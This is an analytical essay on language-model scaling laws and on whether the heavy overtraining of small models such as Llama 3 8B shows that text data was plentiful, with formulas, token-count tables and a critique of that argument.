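# Heavy overtraining of small language models as evidence that text data was not yet scarce

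## Model size, training text and the compute-optimal ratio

A large language model is a program that reads text as tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word, and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. During training, a developer feeds the model text in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. With a fixed amount of computing, the developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. From 2024, several developers trained small models on very large amounts of text. Whether that choice shows that text was plentiful depends on the tradeoff between model size and amount of text.

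The usual measure of a language model's performance is its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and a lower loss is better. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.53 therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8 percent.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A simple approximation gives it:

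C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with a fuller count for six model sizes and found it accurate to within about 10 percent.

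Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 20.2 × 10⁹, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same compute would train a 2-billion-parameter model on 10.1 billion tokens, or a half-billion-parameter model on 40.4 billion. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest final loss.

### Where "20 tokens per parameter" came from

Before 2022, the accepted view was that developers should use additional compute mainly to make models larger. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

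Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reopened the question with more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted, at 1,500 levels of compute, which run had the lowest loss. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each; the losses then form a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. Finally they fitted a formula to all the final losses at once:

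L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as tokens are added. A, B and the two exponents come from the fit. The formula has no term for repetition, so it counts repeated tokens as fresh text.

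*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refit the same data and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the small example, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20.2 billion tokens, has a size penalty of 0.36, a text penalty of 0.35 and a loss of 2.53. Doubling the model and halving the text lowers the size penalty to 0.28 but raises the text penalty to 0.46. Halving the model and doubling the text does roughly the reverse, and either change raises the loss to about 2.55. At the exact optimum, adding one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as adding one percent more tokens.

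All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow at nearly the same rate, so a compute budget a hundred times larger would call for about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction at the budget DeepMind had used for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

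### How far the figure can be trusted

The published formula did not actually support the rule. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, at odds with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got about 20. The cause was mundane: the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper later confirmed. (Rounding in the printed constants made the mismatch with the data look worse still.)

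To explain the older Kaplan result, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced it and then removed its causes one at a time. Kaplan's group had left the model's last layer out of the compute count, used a warm-up phase too long for small models, and not tuned the training settings to each model size. After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues found best ratios between 11 and 22 on one dataset and between 14 and 16 on another, with little or no trend as compute grew. However, their largest model had only 901 million parameters.

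Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, reanalyzed the original runs and found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous. Three readings of the counts differ by up to 15.2 percent, but the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under all of them. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying all the counts by a constant shifts the ratio but leaves it flat across compute budgets, whereas adding a constant, or inflating the counts of small models relative to large ones, makes the best ratio rise or fall with compute. They conclude that the Chinchilla rule is robust. That is fair for the arithmetic on those runs, but a reanalysis of the same experiments cannot show what happens with different text or with thousands of times more compute.

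Estimates of the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters diverge at compute budgets far beyond those in the experiments. In the formula, the ratio grows in proportion to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is training compute, so it stays constant only if α and β are equal. A small difference between them has little effect within the range of the experiments but a large effect at a few thousand times more compute.

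*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained test models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found the best model size at each budget. Meta then extrapolated the trend by a factor of 3,800, to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned for its largest Llama 3 model. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. It also observed that the curve of loss against model size gets flatter around its minimum as compute rises, so a moderate error in the ratio does little harm to a large run.

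The Chinese developer DeepSeek found the opposite tendency. According to *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, an essay that compares several such laws, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53 for Llama 3 and 0.47 for DeepSeek. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, both laws give a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter or slightly more. At 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Llama 3's law gives 41 and DeepSeek's gives 12. The essay also extrapolates experiments by the company Imbue to that scale, gets 154, and concludes that the best ratio for large runs could lie anywhere from 20 to 200.

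Differences in training text probably explain part of the spread in ratios. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that better text lowers the compute-optimal ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues had already found that the ratio fell slightly as compute increased when they trained on computer code instead of general text.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape, because it adds the two penalties as if model size and text did not affect each other. In their measurements extra text makes extra parameters more valuable, and the reverse. They put an exponent k on the sum:

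L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the old formula; on their two main sets of runs the best fit has k between 0.31 and 0.45. One of those sets is Farseer, a public collection of 404 runs. The runs used for the fit end near 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5,000 times more compute, the old formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter. The new one gives between 20 and 40 from the same data, as do estimates that use the measured losses without assuming any formula. Under the new formula, the best ratio falls with compute on Farseer but rises on Meta's own set of runs. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

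*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), by contrast, argues that both exponents equal one third everywhere. The best ratio would then not change with compute, and would equal the cube of the ratio between the two fitted coefficients. But because of the cube, a 26 percent error in the ratio of the coefficients would double the estimated best ratio.

Estimates of the tokens-per-parameter ratio differ more than the amounts of text they imply. Porian and colleagues write the ratio as C/(6N²), so for a given compute, the number of tokens grows only with the square root of the ratio. At 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ratio of 12 calls for about 9 trillion tokens and a ratio of 154 for about 32 trillion, so a thirteenfold difference in the ratio changes the text needed by a factor of about 3.5.

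### Two measures of overtraining

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. By the formula, more fresh text never raises the loss, but it gives less improvement per FLOP than a larger model would have given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget.

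"Overtrained 5x" means that the ratio is five times the compute-optimal one. How much extra text this takes depends on what the comparison holds fixed. The 1-billion-parameter model can serve again, with the loss formula and the refitted constants:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to compute-optimal | 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 |
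| Same model, five times the text | 1 billion | 101 billion | 101 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
| Same compute, smaller model | 0.45 billion | 45 billion | 101 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.55 |

If the model's size stays the same, a ratio five times higher takes five times the text and five times the compute. If the compute stays the same, the model shrinks by √5, about 2.2, and the text grows by only the same factor. (The predicted losses deserve some caution, since Videau and colleagues found that the additive formula errs most where model and text are far out of balance.)

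The gap between the two measures widens with the degree of overtraining. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 15 trillion tokens, some 94 times the text that the Chinchilla rule prescribes for a model of that size. A compute-optimal run with the same 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would have had about 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla itself, so Meta used only about ten times as much text as that run would have. The figure of 94 also depends on the optimal ratio, which is uncertain. With Llama 3's own scaling exponent, the optimal ratio at that compute is nearer 32 tokens per parameter, and the model's ratio is about 60 times that.

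"Nearly a hundred times too much text" therefore overstates how much more text Meta used than an efficient run with the same compute would have needed. A frontier model (one trained with about the most compute anyone uses at the time) uses so much more compute than a heavily overtrained small model that it can need more text even at the compute-optimal ratio.

The dispute about scarce text starts from the claim that the largest pretraining runs, in which models first learn from raw text, grew little between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2025. One proposed reason was a shortage of text. Some people argued against this explanation by pointing out that developers were training small models on trillions more tokens than the compute-optimal ratio called for.

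## How heavily small models were trained

The best-documented case of overtraining is Llama, Meta's series of openly released language models, because Meta published the sizes and training token counts of most of the models. Between February 2023 and April 2024, Meta increased the training tokens for its smallest general model fifteenfold, while the model grew by only about a fifth.

### From 1 trillion tokens to 15 trillion

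In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described the first four LLaMA models, which have 6.7 to 65.2 billion parameters. They trained the smallest, LLaMA 7B, on 1 trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter. They deliberately departed from the Chinchilla rule to get a model that would take little compute to run. They noted that Hoffmann's group had recommended 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but that LLaMA 7B was still improving after 1 trillion.

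Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) released *Llama 2* in July. They trained all four model sizes on 2 trillion tokens each, which they considered a good compromise between performance and cost. That was 286 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model. Their plots of training loss showed no sign of saturation after 2 trillion tokens.

Llama 3 8B, which Meta (2024) announced in April 2024, was a much larger step, with 15 trillion training tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. According to Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), a newsletter article published on the day of the release, the 12 trillion tokens used to train DBRX, another open model, had looked like an outlier until then.

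The amount of text grew even more than the token counts suggest, because Meta also changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The new one has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so it can cut text into longer pieces. On a sample of English, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports, the average token went from 3.17 characters to 3.94. At those rates, 2 trillion old tokens hold about 6 trillion characters and 15 trillion new ones about 59 trillion. That is a ninefold increase in text, against 7.5-fold in tokens. (Meta's announcement gives a slightly smaller effect, up to 15 percent fewer tokens for the same text.)

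Scores rose with token counts. On MMLU, LLaMA 7B scored 35.1 percent, Llama 2 7B scored 45.3 and Llama 3 8B scored 66.6. Llama 2 70B, almost nine times as large as Llama 3 8B, scored 69.7 with a similar amount of training compute (8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B). But the number of tokens alone can't explain the improvement, since Meta attributes Llama 3's gains to better and more varied data as well as longer training.

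### Meta's report of steady improvement

In the announcement, Meta wrote that the 8B and 70B models "continued to improve log-linearly after we trained them on up to 15T tokens". This means that each doubling of the tokens brings the same gain. Going from 200 billion tokens to 15 trillion takes a little over six doublings, and the last doubling, from 7.5 trillion to 15 trillion, uses as many tokens as all the training before it. An additional trillion tokens therefore improves a model much less late in training than early on.

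A constant gain per doubling of training tokens is still more than the loss formula predicts, since in the formula each doubling helps less than the one before. With the refitted constants, the text penalty of an 8-billion-parameter model falls from 0.165 at 160 billion tokens to 0.031 at 15 trillion. The first doubling after 160 billion lowers the loss by 0.037, while the doubling that ends at 15 trillion lowers it by 0.009, about a quarter as much.

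The formula and Meta's statement may both be right. A benchmark score can keep rising steadily while the loss flattens out, and Meta did not say which measure of performance it meant or give figures for intermediate stages of training. The formula is also least reliable for models this far from the compute-optimal ratio. Meta's statement is decent evidence that the 8B model was still improving at 15 trillion tokens, but much weaker evidence of how fast.

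Measurements from outside Meta also show gains well past the compute-optimal point, though on a far smaller model. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), which proposes a new model design, also reports results for a conventional model with 238 million parameters. Trained on 12.5 billion tokens, about 53 per parameter, the conventional model reached a perplexity of 14.65. Trained on 100 billion, about 420 per parameter, it reached 12.15. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell from 2.68 to 2.50. The longer run used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, which is still less than a quarter of the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

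Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, interpreted Meta's result more boldly. According to The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*, he took it as a hint that most language models in use were nowhere near convergence, the point where further training stops helping. The same models can also be described as overtrained, because Karpathy's "undertrained" compares a run with the longest one that would still improve the model. He pointed out that the Chinchilla rule doesn't give that length. The upper end of his range is a guess, because training Llama 2 7B a thousand times longer would take 2,000 trillion tokens, far more than Meta tried.

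### Why the figure is 75, 94 or "nearly 100"

Published figures for the overtraining of Llama 3 8B differ because they start from different estimates of the optimum. Meta put the compute-optimal amount for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, and the 15 trillion used in training is 75 times that. Willison repeats this figure in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. The figure of 94 times comes from the usual 20 tokens per parameter, which gives an optimum of 160 billion. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online book, rounds 94 to "nearly 100 times". Meta also rounds, to "two orders of magnitude more data".

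Meta did not explain its figure of 200 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. It may be a round number, since the LLaMA paper had quoted the same figure as the recommendation for a 10-billion-parameter model.

Confusing tokens per parameter with multiples of the recommended ratio causes larger errors. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio and Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, at about 857 times. Those numbers are actually tokens per parameter. Dividing them by the recommended 20 gives about 14 times for Llama 2 7B and 43 times for Gemma 7B. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) avoids the problem by counting training tokens in multiples of the Chinchilla amount. On that scale, OLMo 7B, an openly documented model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, is at 17.5 and Llama 3 70B is at a little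 over 10.

### What the 8B run cost

Training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same approximation, LLaMA 7B had taken about 4 × 10²² and Llama 2 7B about 8.4 × 10²². Meta therefore used eighteen times as much compute for the smallest Llama 3 model as it had for the smallest LLaMA model fourteen months earlier. Llama 3 8B also took more compute than Gopher, which is 35 times its size, but only about 2 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for its flagship, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

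The share is higher when measured in chip time. Meta reports in its model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a released model, that training took 1.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the 8B model and 6.4 million for the 70B model. The smaller model took a fifth of the larger one's chip time, although it needed only about a ninth of the operations. For the flagship, Meta reports a speed of around 400 trillion operations per second on each chip. At that speed, the flagship's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 26 million chip hours, so the 8B model used about 5 percent as much chip time.

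### Token counts within model families

Comparing models of different sizes from the same developer is more informative than looking at a single ratio. Meta published enough information to do this for four generations of models, and figures for a few models from other developers give some context.

Llama 4 Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active ones. Each model therefore has two ratios, one based on active parameters and one on total parameters. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes from outside Meta, lists 17 billion active parameters for both models, with a total of 109 billion for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick. Their token counts, which Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes from Meta's model card, include images as well as text, so they overstate the amount of text.

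| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 6.7 billion; 13 billion | 1.0 trillion each | 149; 77 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 32.5 billion; 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion each | 43; 21 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion | 2.0 trillion each | 286; 154; 59; 29 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8 billion; 70 billion | 15 trillion each | 1,875; 214 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
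| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 17 billion active, 109 billion total | about 40 trillion | 2,350 active; 367 total |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 17 billion active, 400 billion total | about 22 trillion | 1,290 active; 55 total |
| Gemma (2024) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| OLMo (2024) | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |

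Meta has varied how much data its smaller models get relative to its larger ones. In the first LLaMA family, the two smaller models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. All the Llama 2 models were trained on the same 2 trillion. In Llama 3, the 8B and 70B models got about 15 trillion each, and the flagship got only 4 percent more. In Llama 4, Scout got almost twice as many tokens as Maverick, though it has roughly a quarter as many total parameters.

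When every model in a family is trained on the same number of tokens, tokens per parameter are inversely proportional to model size. The Llama 3 family therefore ranges from 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 39 for the largest, close to the 41 that Meta's scaling law gave for the largest model's compute budget. The 70B model lies in between. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses it as an example of training compute growing while model size stays the same. Llama 3 70B took 7.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B.

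Two models trained on equal amounts of text were not necessarily trained on the same text. Meta's model card gives a data cutoff of March 2023 for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for Llama 3 70B. Interconnects first suspected that the March date was a typo, then learned that it was correct and concluded that Meta had not trained the two models on the same data.

Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in the table, Llama 3 8B has the highest ratio, about twice that of Gemma 2 and OLMo 3. But those two also have more than 40 times the Chinchilla ratio, so other developers besides Meta overtrained heavily too. The practice continued after Llama 3. *Hyperloop Transformers*, from April 2026, describes training well beyond the Chinchilla amount as typical of modern models, citing Llama 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B as examples.

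### Tokens processed and distinct tokens

The token counts in the table are tokens processed during training, so a document used twice is counted twice. The counts therefore do not give the size of a developer's text pool, which is the set of distinct tokens it has collected and judged good enough to train on.

In the first LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues listed each source's share of the training mix and the number of passes, or epochs, they made over it in the 1.4-trillion-token runs. They went through Wikipedia 2.45 times, books 2.23 times, and most of the web text only about 1.1 times, and they used just 64 percent of the code they had collected. Dividing each source's tokens by its passes gives roughly 1.2 trillion distinct tokens, so only about an eighth of each run was repetition.

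The smaller LLaMA models were trained on 1 trillion tokens of the same mix, so they made proportionally fewer passes over each source. LLaMA 7B made about 1.75 passes over Wikipedia and processed only about four fifths of the largest source, pages from the web archive Common Crawl.

Less is public about the later models. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they sampled the most factual sources more heavily for Llama 2, to increase the model's knowledge and reduce its false statements. Heavier sampling can mean more repetition. Their paper gives 2 trillion training tokens, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. The smaller number might be the amount of distinct text and the larger one the total processed, including repeats, but Meta did not explain the discrepancy.

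For Llama 4, the length of the training runs clearly differs from the size of the data mixture, which Meta described as more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Meta trained Maverick on 22 trillion tokens, too few to cover the whole mixture. Scout's 40 trillion may include repeated data, but "more than 30 trillion" is too imprecise to prove it. For Llama 3 8B, the total of 15 trillion training tokens doesn't show how much of the data was distinct or how good it was.

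Developers of closed models generally do not publish parameter or token counts. OpenAI disclosed neither for GPT-4, so a table like this cannot show whether OpenAI trained its small models on as much text as its largest ones.

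## What "scarce text" can mean, and the argument from overtraining

The usual, intuitive argument from these token counts is that a developer running out of text would not have trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. But people in this debate use "scarce" for at least four different conditions. The argument also assumes that training a small model on text leaves the developer with less text, which is doubtful.

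### Four kinds of scarcity

The most literal kind of scarcity is exhaustion, when developers have already trained on all the text there is. By this standard, text was not scarce in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected when training sets would be as large as the whole stock of public human text, and a 2024 revision projected that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary of the revised paper, *Will we run out of data*, puts the usable stock on the order of 300 trillion tokens, twenty times what Meta used.

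A developer can only train on text it can get, though, and access differs. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) describes a preprint by Longpre and colleagues on websites that block the crawlers that collect training text. In the best and most-used web content, the share of tokens behind such restrictions rose sharply from under 3 percent. In Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data*, Nathan Lambert argues that the shortage is one of open training data. He expects companies like OpenAI and Google to get past it with synthetic data, meaning model-written text.

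Text might also count as scarce whenever more distinct text would improve the model. This definition is too weak to be much use, because the text penalty in the loss formula never reaches zero, so every model ever trained was short of text in this sense. The size of the improvement is what matters. With the refitted constants, going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion fresh tokens would lower the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.007.

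Good text can be scarce even when poor text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance, a definition they admit is vague. They estimate that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without harming the model much. The amount of text available to a developer therefore depends on its quality standard, and it can get more tokens by lowering that standard.

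Finally, text can be short relative to compute, even when there is a great deal of it. If a compute-optimal run needs r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and putting this into C ≈ 6ND gives:

C ≈ 6D²/r

Without repetition, a pool of 15 trillion tokens is enough for compute-optimal runs of up to 6.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. That is nearly twice the compute Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter flagship. If the ratio is 41, as Meta's scaling law implied at that scale, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Meta used. Nobody knows the optimal ratio well, so it is uncertain whether the pool is enough for a compute-optimal run as large as Meta's.

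The compute that a training run can use grows with the square of the amount of text, so modest amounts of extra text can absorb enormous amounts of compute. *The data bottleneck that threatens to strangle scaling* applies this to repetition, calculating that 16 passes through a dataset can use 256 times as much compute as one. For a public web dataset of 30 trillion tokens, that would be about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and would cost between 65 and 350 billion dollars. Later passes teach a model less, however, so the extra compute would be used less effectively. The squaring also magnifies uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the data available by 2030 will be equivalent to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, a fiftyfold range. The largest training run that data would allow then ranges from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of more than three thousand.

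According to Fortune (2024), Epoch AI found that the text used to train language models had been growing about 2.5 times a year and compute about 4 times. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, four times the compute requires only twice the text, so developers were adding text somewhat faster than the compute-optimal rule required. Some of this growth was probably making up for models like GPT-3, which had used so little text for their size.

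Clearly, text had not run out in 2024 and more of it would have helped at least slightly, so the disagreement is about whether good text was scarce and whether text was scarce relative to compute.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument from overtraining has five steps:

1. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.
2. A developer does not put a scarce input to a low-value use.
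3. So text was not scarce for small models.
4. So text was not scarce for frontier models.
5. So a shortage of text did not hold back the frontier runs of 2023–2025.

The starting fact is solid, although some of the 15 trillion tokens may be repeats.

It is harder to justify concluding from small models that text was not scarce for frontier models, because the two need very different amounts of it. A compute-optimal run with the compute of Llama 3 8B needs about 1.5 trillion tokens. A run with ten times the compute of the Llama 3 flagship needs about 36 trillion, even at 20 tokens per parameter. A pool of text that is more than enough for the small run can be less than half of what the large one needs.

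There is one way to rescue this move. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, by Vladimir Nesov, claims that a shortage of text reaches small models first, because training them on outrageous amounts of it is cheap. If so, and small models had not yet run short, then large ones had not either. But this depends on small models having had enough text, and a count of 15 trillion tokens doesn't establish that, because a developer that gave its 8B model every token it had would report the same kind of number.

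The last step also requires a particular kind of scarcity. To claim that a shortage held back frontier runs is to claim that the scarce input was the binding limit, meaning that more of it would have improved the result with the other inputs held fixed. A developer could have enough tokens for a compute-optimal run and still get a much worse result because too few of them were of good quality.

### Training does not use text up

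The second step, that a developer doesn't waste a scarce input, works well for inputs that get used up. Meta can't reuse the chip time that went into Llama 3 8B to train a larger model. If chips are short, training a small model leaves less chip time for other models, so Meta's decision to train one is some evidence of how much the company valued it.

Text is different because a developer can train any number of models on the same text. After Meta trains an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens, all 15 trillion are still available for the 405B model. Training the small model uses up only compute, in this case about 2 percent as much as the 405B model used. So even a developer very short of text would have no reason to keep it from its small models. The second step of the argument is generally true of scarce inputs, but it doesn't apply to text.

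A model learns less from a page on the tenth pass than on the first. But this affects only the model that has already trained on the page. A second model can learn as much from it as if the first had never existed.

Collecting and cleaning text costs money, but Meta would have needed a collection of about this size even without the 8B model, because it trained the flagship on slightly more tokens. The argument would be stronger if Meta had gathered several trillion additional tokens only for the 8B model, since that would suggest that more text was easy to get.

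A weaker version of the argument holds. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on ten times as much text as a compute-optimal run with the same compute would have needed. A developer with a tenth of that text would have had to repeat it many times. The model is therefore good evidence that Meta had plenty of text relative to that run's compute, but little evidence about whether it had enough for a run with fifty times the compute.

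### Two imaginary developers

Suppose a text-poor developer has 15 trillion tokens of good text and 10²⁷ FLOP of compute, about 26 times the amount used to train the Llama 3 flagship. At 20 tokens per parameter, the developer's flagship should have 2.9 trillion parameters and train on 58 trillion tokens, nearly four times the text the developer has.

A developer short of text can train on what it has about four times. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repetition made up for the loss of up to 75 percent of the text, so four passes should work fairly well. The developer can also train a larger model on the same text than the compute-optimal ratio recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling,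 but would require two to three orders of magnitude more actual compute.

The text-poor developer has no reason to leave out any of its 15 trillion tokens when training its 8B model, because one pass over all of them takes less than a thousandth of its compute. It would probably keep repeating the data until repetition stopped helping. Four passes, or 60 trillion tokens, would take only 0.3 percent of its compute. *Musings on Text Data Wall* reports that repeating data beyond about 60 passes made models worse in small experiments, and even 60 passes would take only about 4 percent of the developer's compute.

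Now suppose another developer, the compute-poor one, has 500 trillion tokens of usable text but only 10²⁵ FLOP for its flagship, about a quarter of what Meta used. At the same ratio, its flagship would have about 290 billion parameters and be trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, just over 1 percent of the available text.

The compute-poor developer can't train an 8B model on all its text, since that would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the compute of its flagship. But if it expects many people to use the small model, it might well train it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 percent as much compute as the flagship. It would choose the best 3 percent of its text and stop when another trillion tokens no longer justified the chip time.

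Both developers can therefore train an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens. The text-poor developer would do at least that much, while for the compute-poor developer it is one of many options. An outsider who knows only the small model's size and token count can't tell which developer trained it.

### What plentiful and scarce text predict

The two developers differ in other ways, some of which outsiders can see. In the table, "plentiful" and "scarce" describe the supply of text relative to the developer's compute.

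| What to look at | If text is plentiful | If text is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts across model sizes | Counts vary with compute and expected use; a heavily used small model can get more tokens than the flagship | Every model gets at least the whole pool, so counts are close together unless small models get extra passes |
| Repetition | Little, except for the best sources | Several passes over most of the pool, with the most on small models |
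| Filtering | Strict, and the developer fills the gap with other fresh text | Looser, or strict with more repetition of what is left |
| Spending on new data | Small next to spending on chips | Purchases, licences and synthetic text, even at high prices |

The token counts of Llama 3 look more like the scarce column because they are nearly the same for all three models, as if each had gone through the whole collection. But Meta's scaling law recommended about 16.5 trillion tokens for the flagship, so its count would have been similar with unlimited text. The 8B and 70B models also had different data cutoffs, which is evidence against the idea that every model used up a single pool.

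Nesov finds it odd that publicly reported small models are not trained on much more data than publicly reported compute-optimal ones, even though developers could do this by repeating existing text. This fits neither column well, since a developer with plentiful text could give its small models more fresh tokens, and one with scarce text could give them more passes. The explanation may simply be that preparing one large dataset and training every model on it once is convenient, and that until 2023 many people believed repeating text did serious harm.

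Meta has not said how much text it repeated for Llama 3, but it has described its filtering. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Its staff noticed that this also removed high-quality text that occurred often, but kept the rule because the results improved. Meta also reduced the share of subjects that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. A developer short of text would hesitate to do either, so these choices suggest that Meta had plenty.

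Strict filtering does not by itself show that text was plentiful, because a developer short of text might also filter strictly. *Musings on Text Data Wall* describes an experiment in which training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on the whole. Strict filtering therefore suggests plentiful text only if the developer did not repeat the text that remained, and it is unknown whether Llama 3's developer did.

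TheWrap's *Are LLMs About To Hit A Wall?* reports that Meta considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to find more text. The purchase would have added little text, so Meta's interest is not clear evidence of a shortage. Villalobos and colleagues give an average length of about 587,000 characters for the texts in Books3, a collection of books, and about 4.3 characters per token. A hundred thousand books of that length would contain around 14 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 8B was trained on. Buying a publisher makes sense mainly as a way to get better text, rather than more of it.

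Low spending on new writing would not prove that text was plentiful either, because new writing is so expensive that even a developer short of text would look for alternatives. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Opposite readings of the same 15 trillion tokens

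In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues write that, with a fixed training budget, overtraining saves compute when the model is in use but takes more text. They say this was attractive because compute was "relatively scarce compared to data", and give Llama 3 as an example of the result. This claim about scarcity is close to the conclusion of the argument from overtraining, but they assume it and use it to explain why developers overtrained. Their appendix is a sensible explanation of Llama 3, but it offers no independent evidence that text was plentiful.

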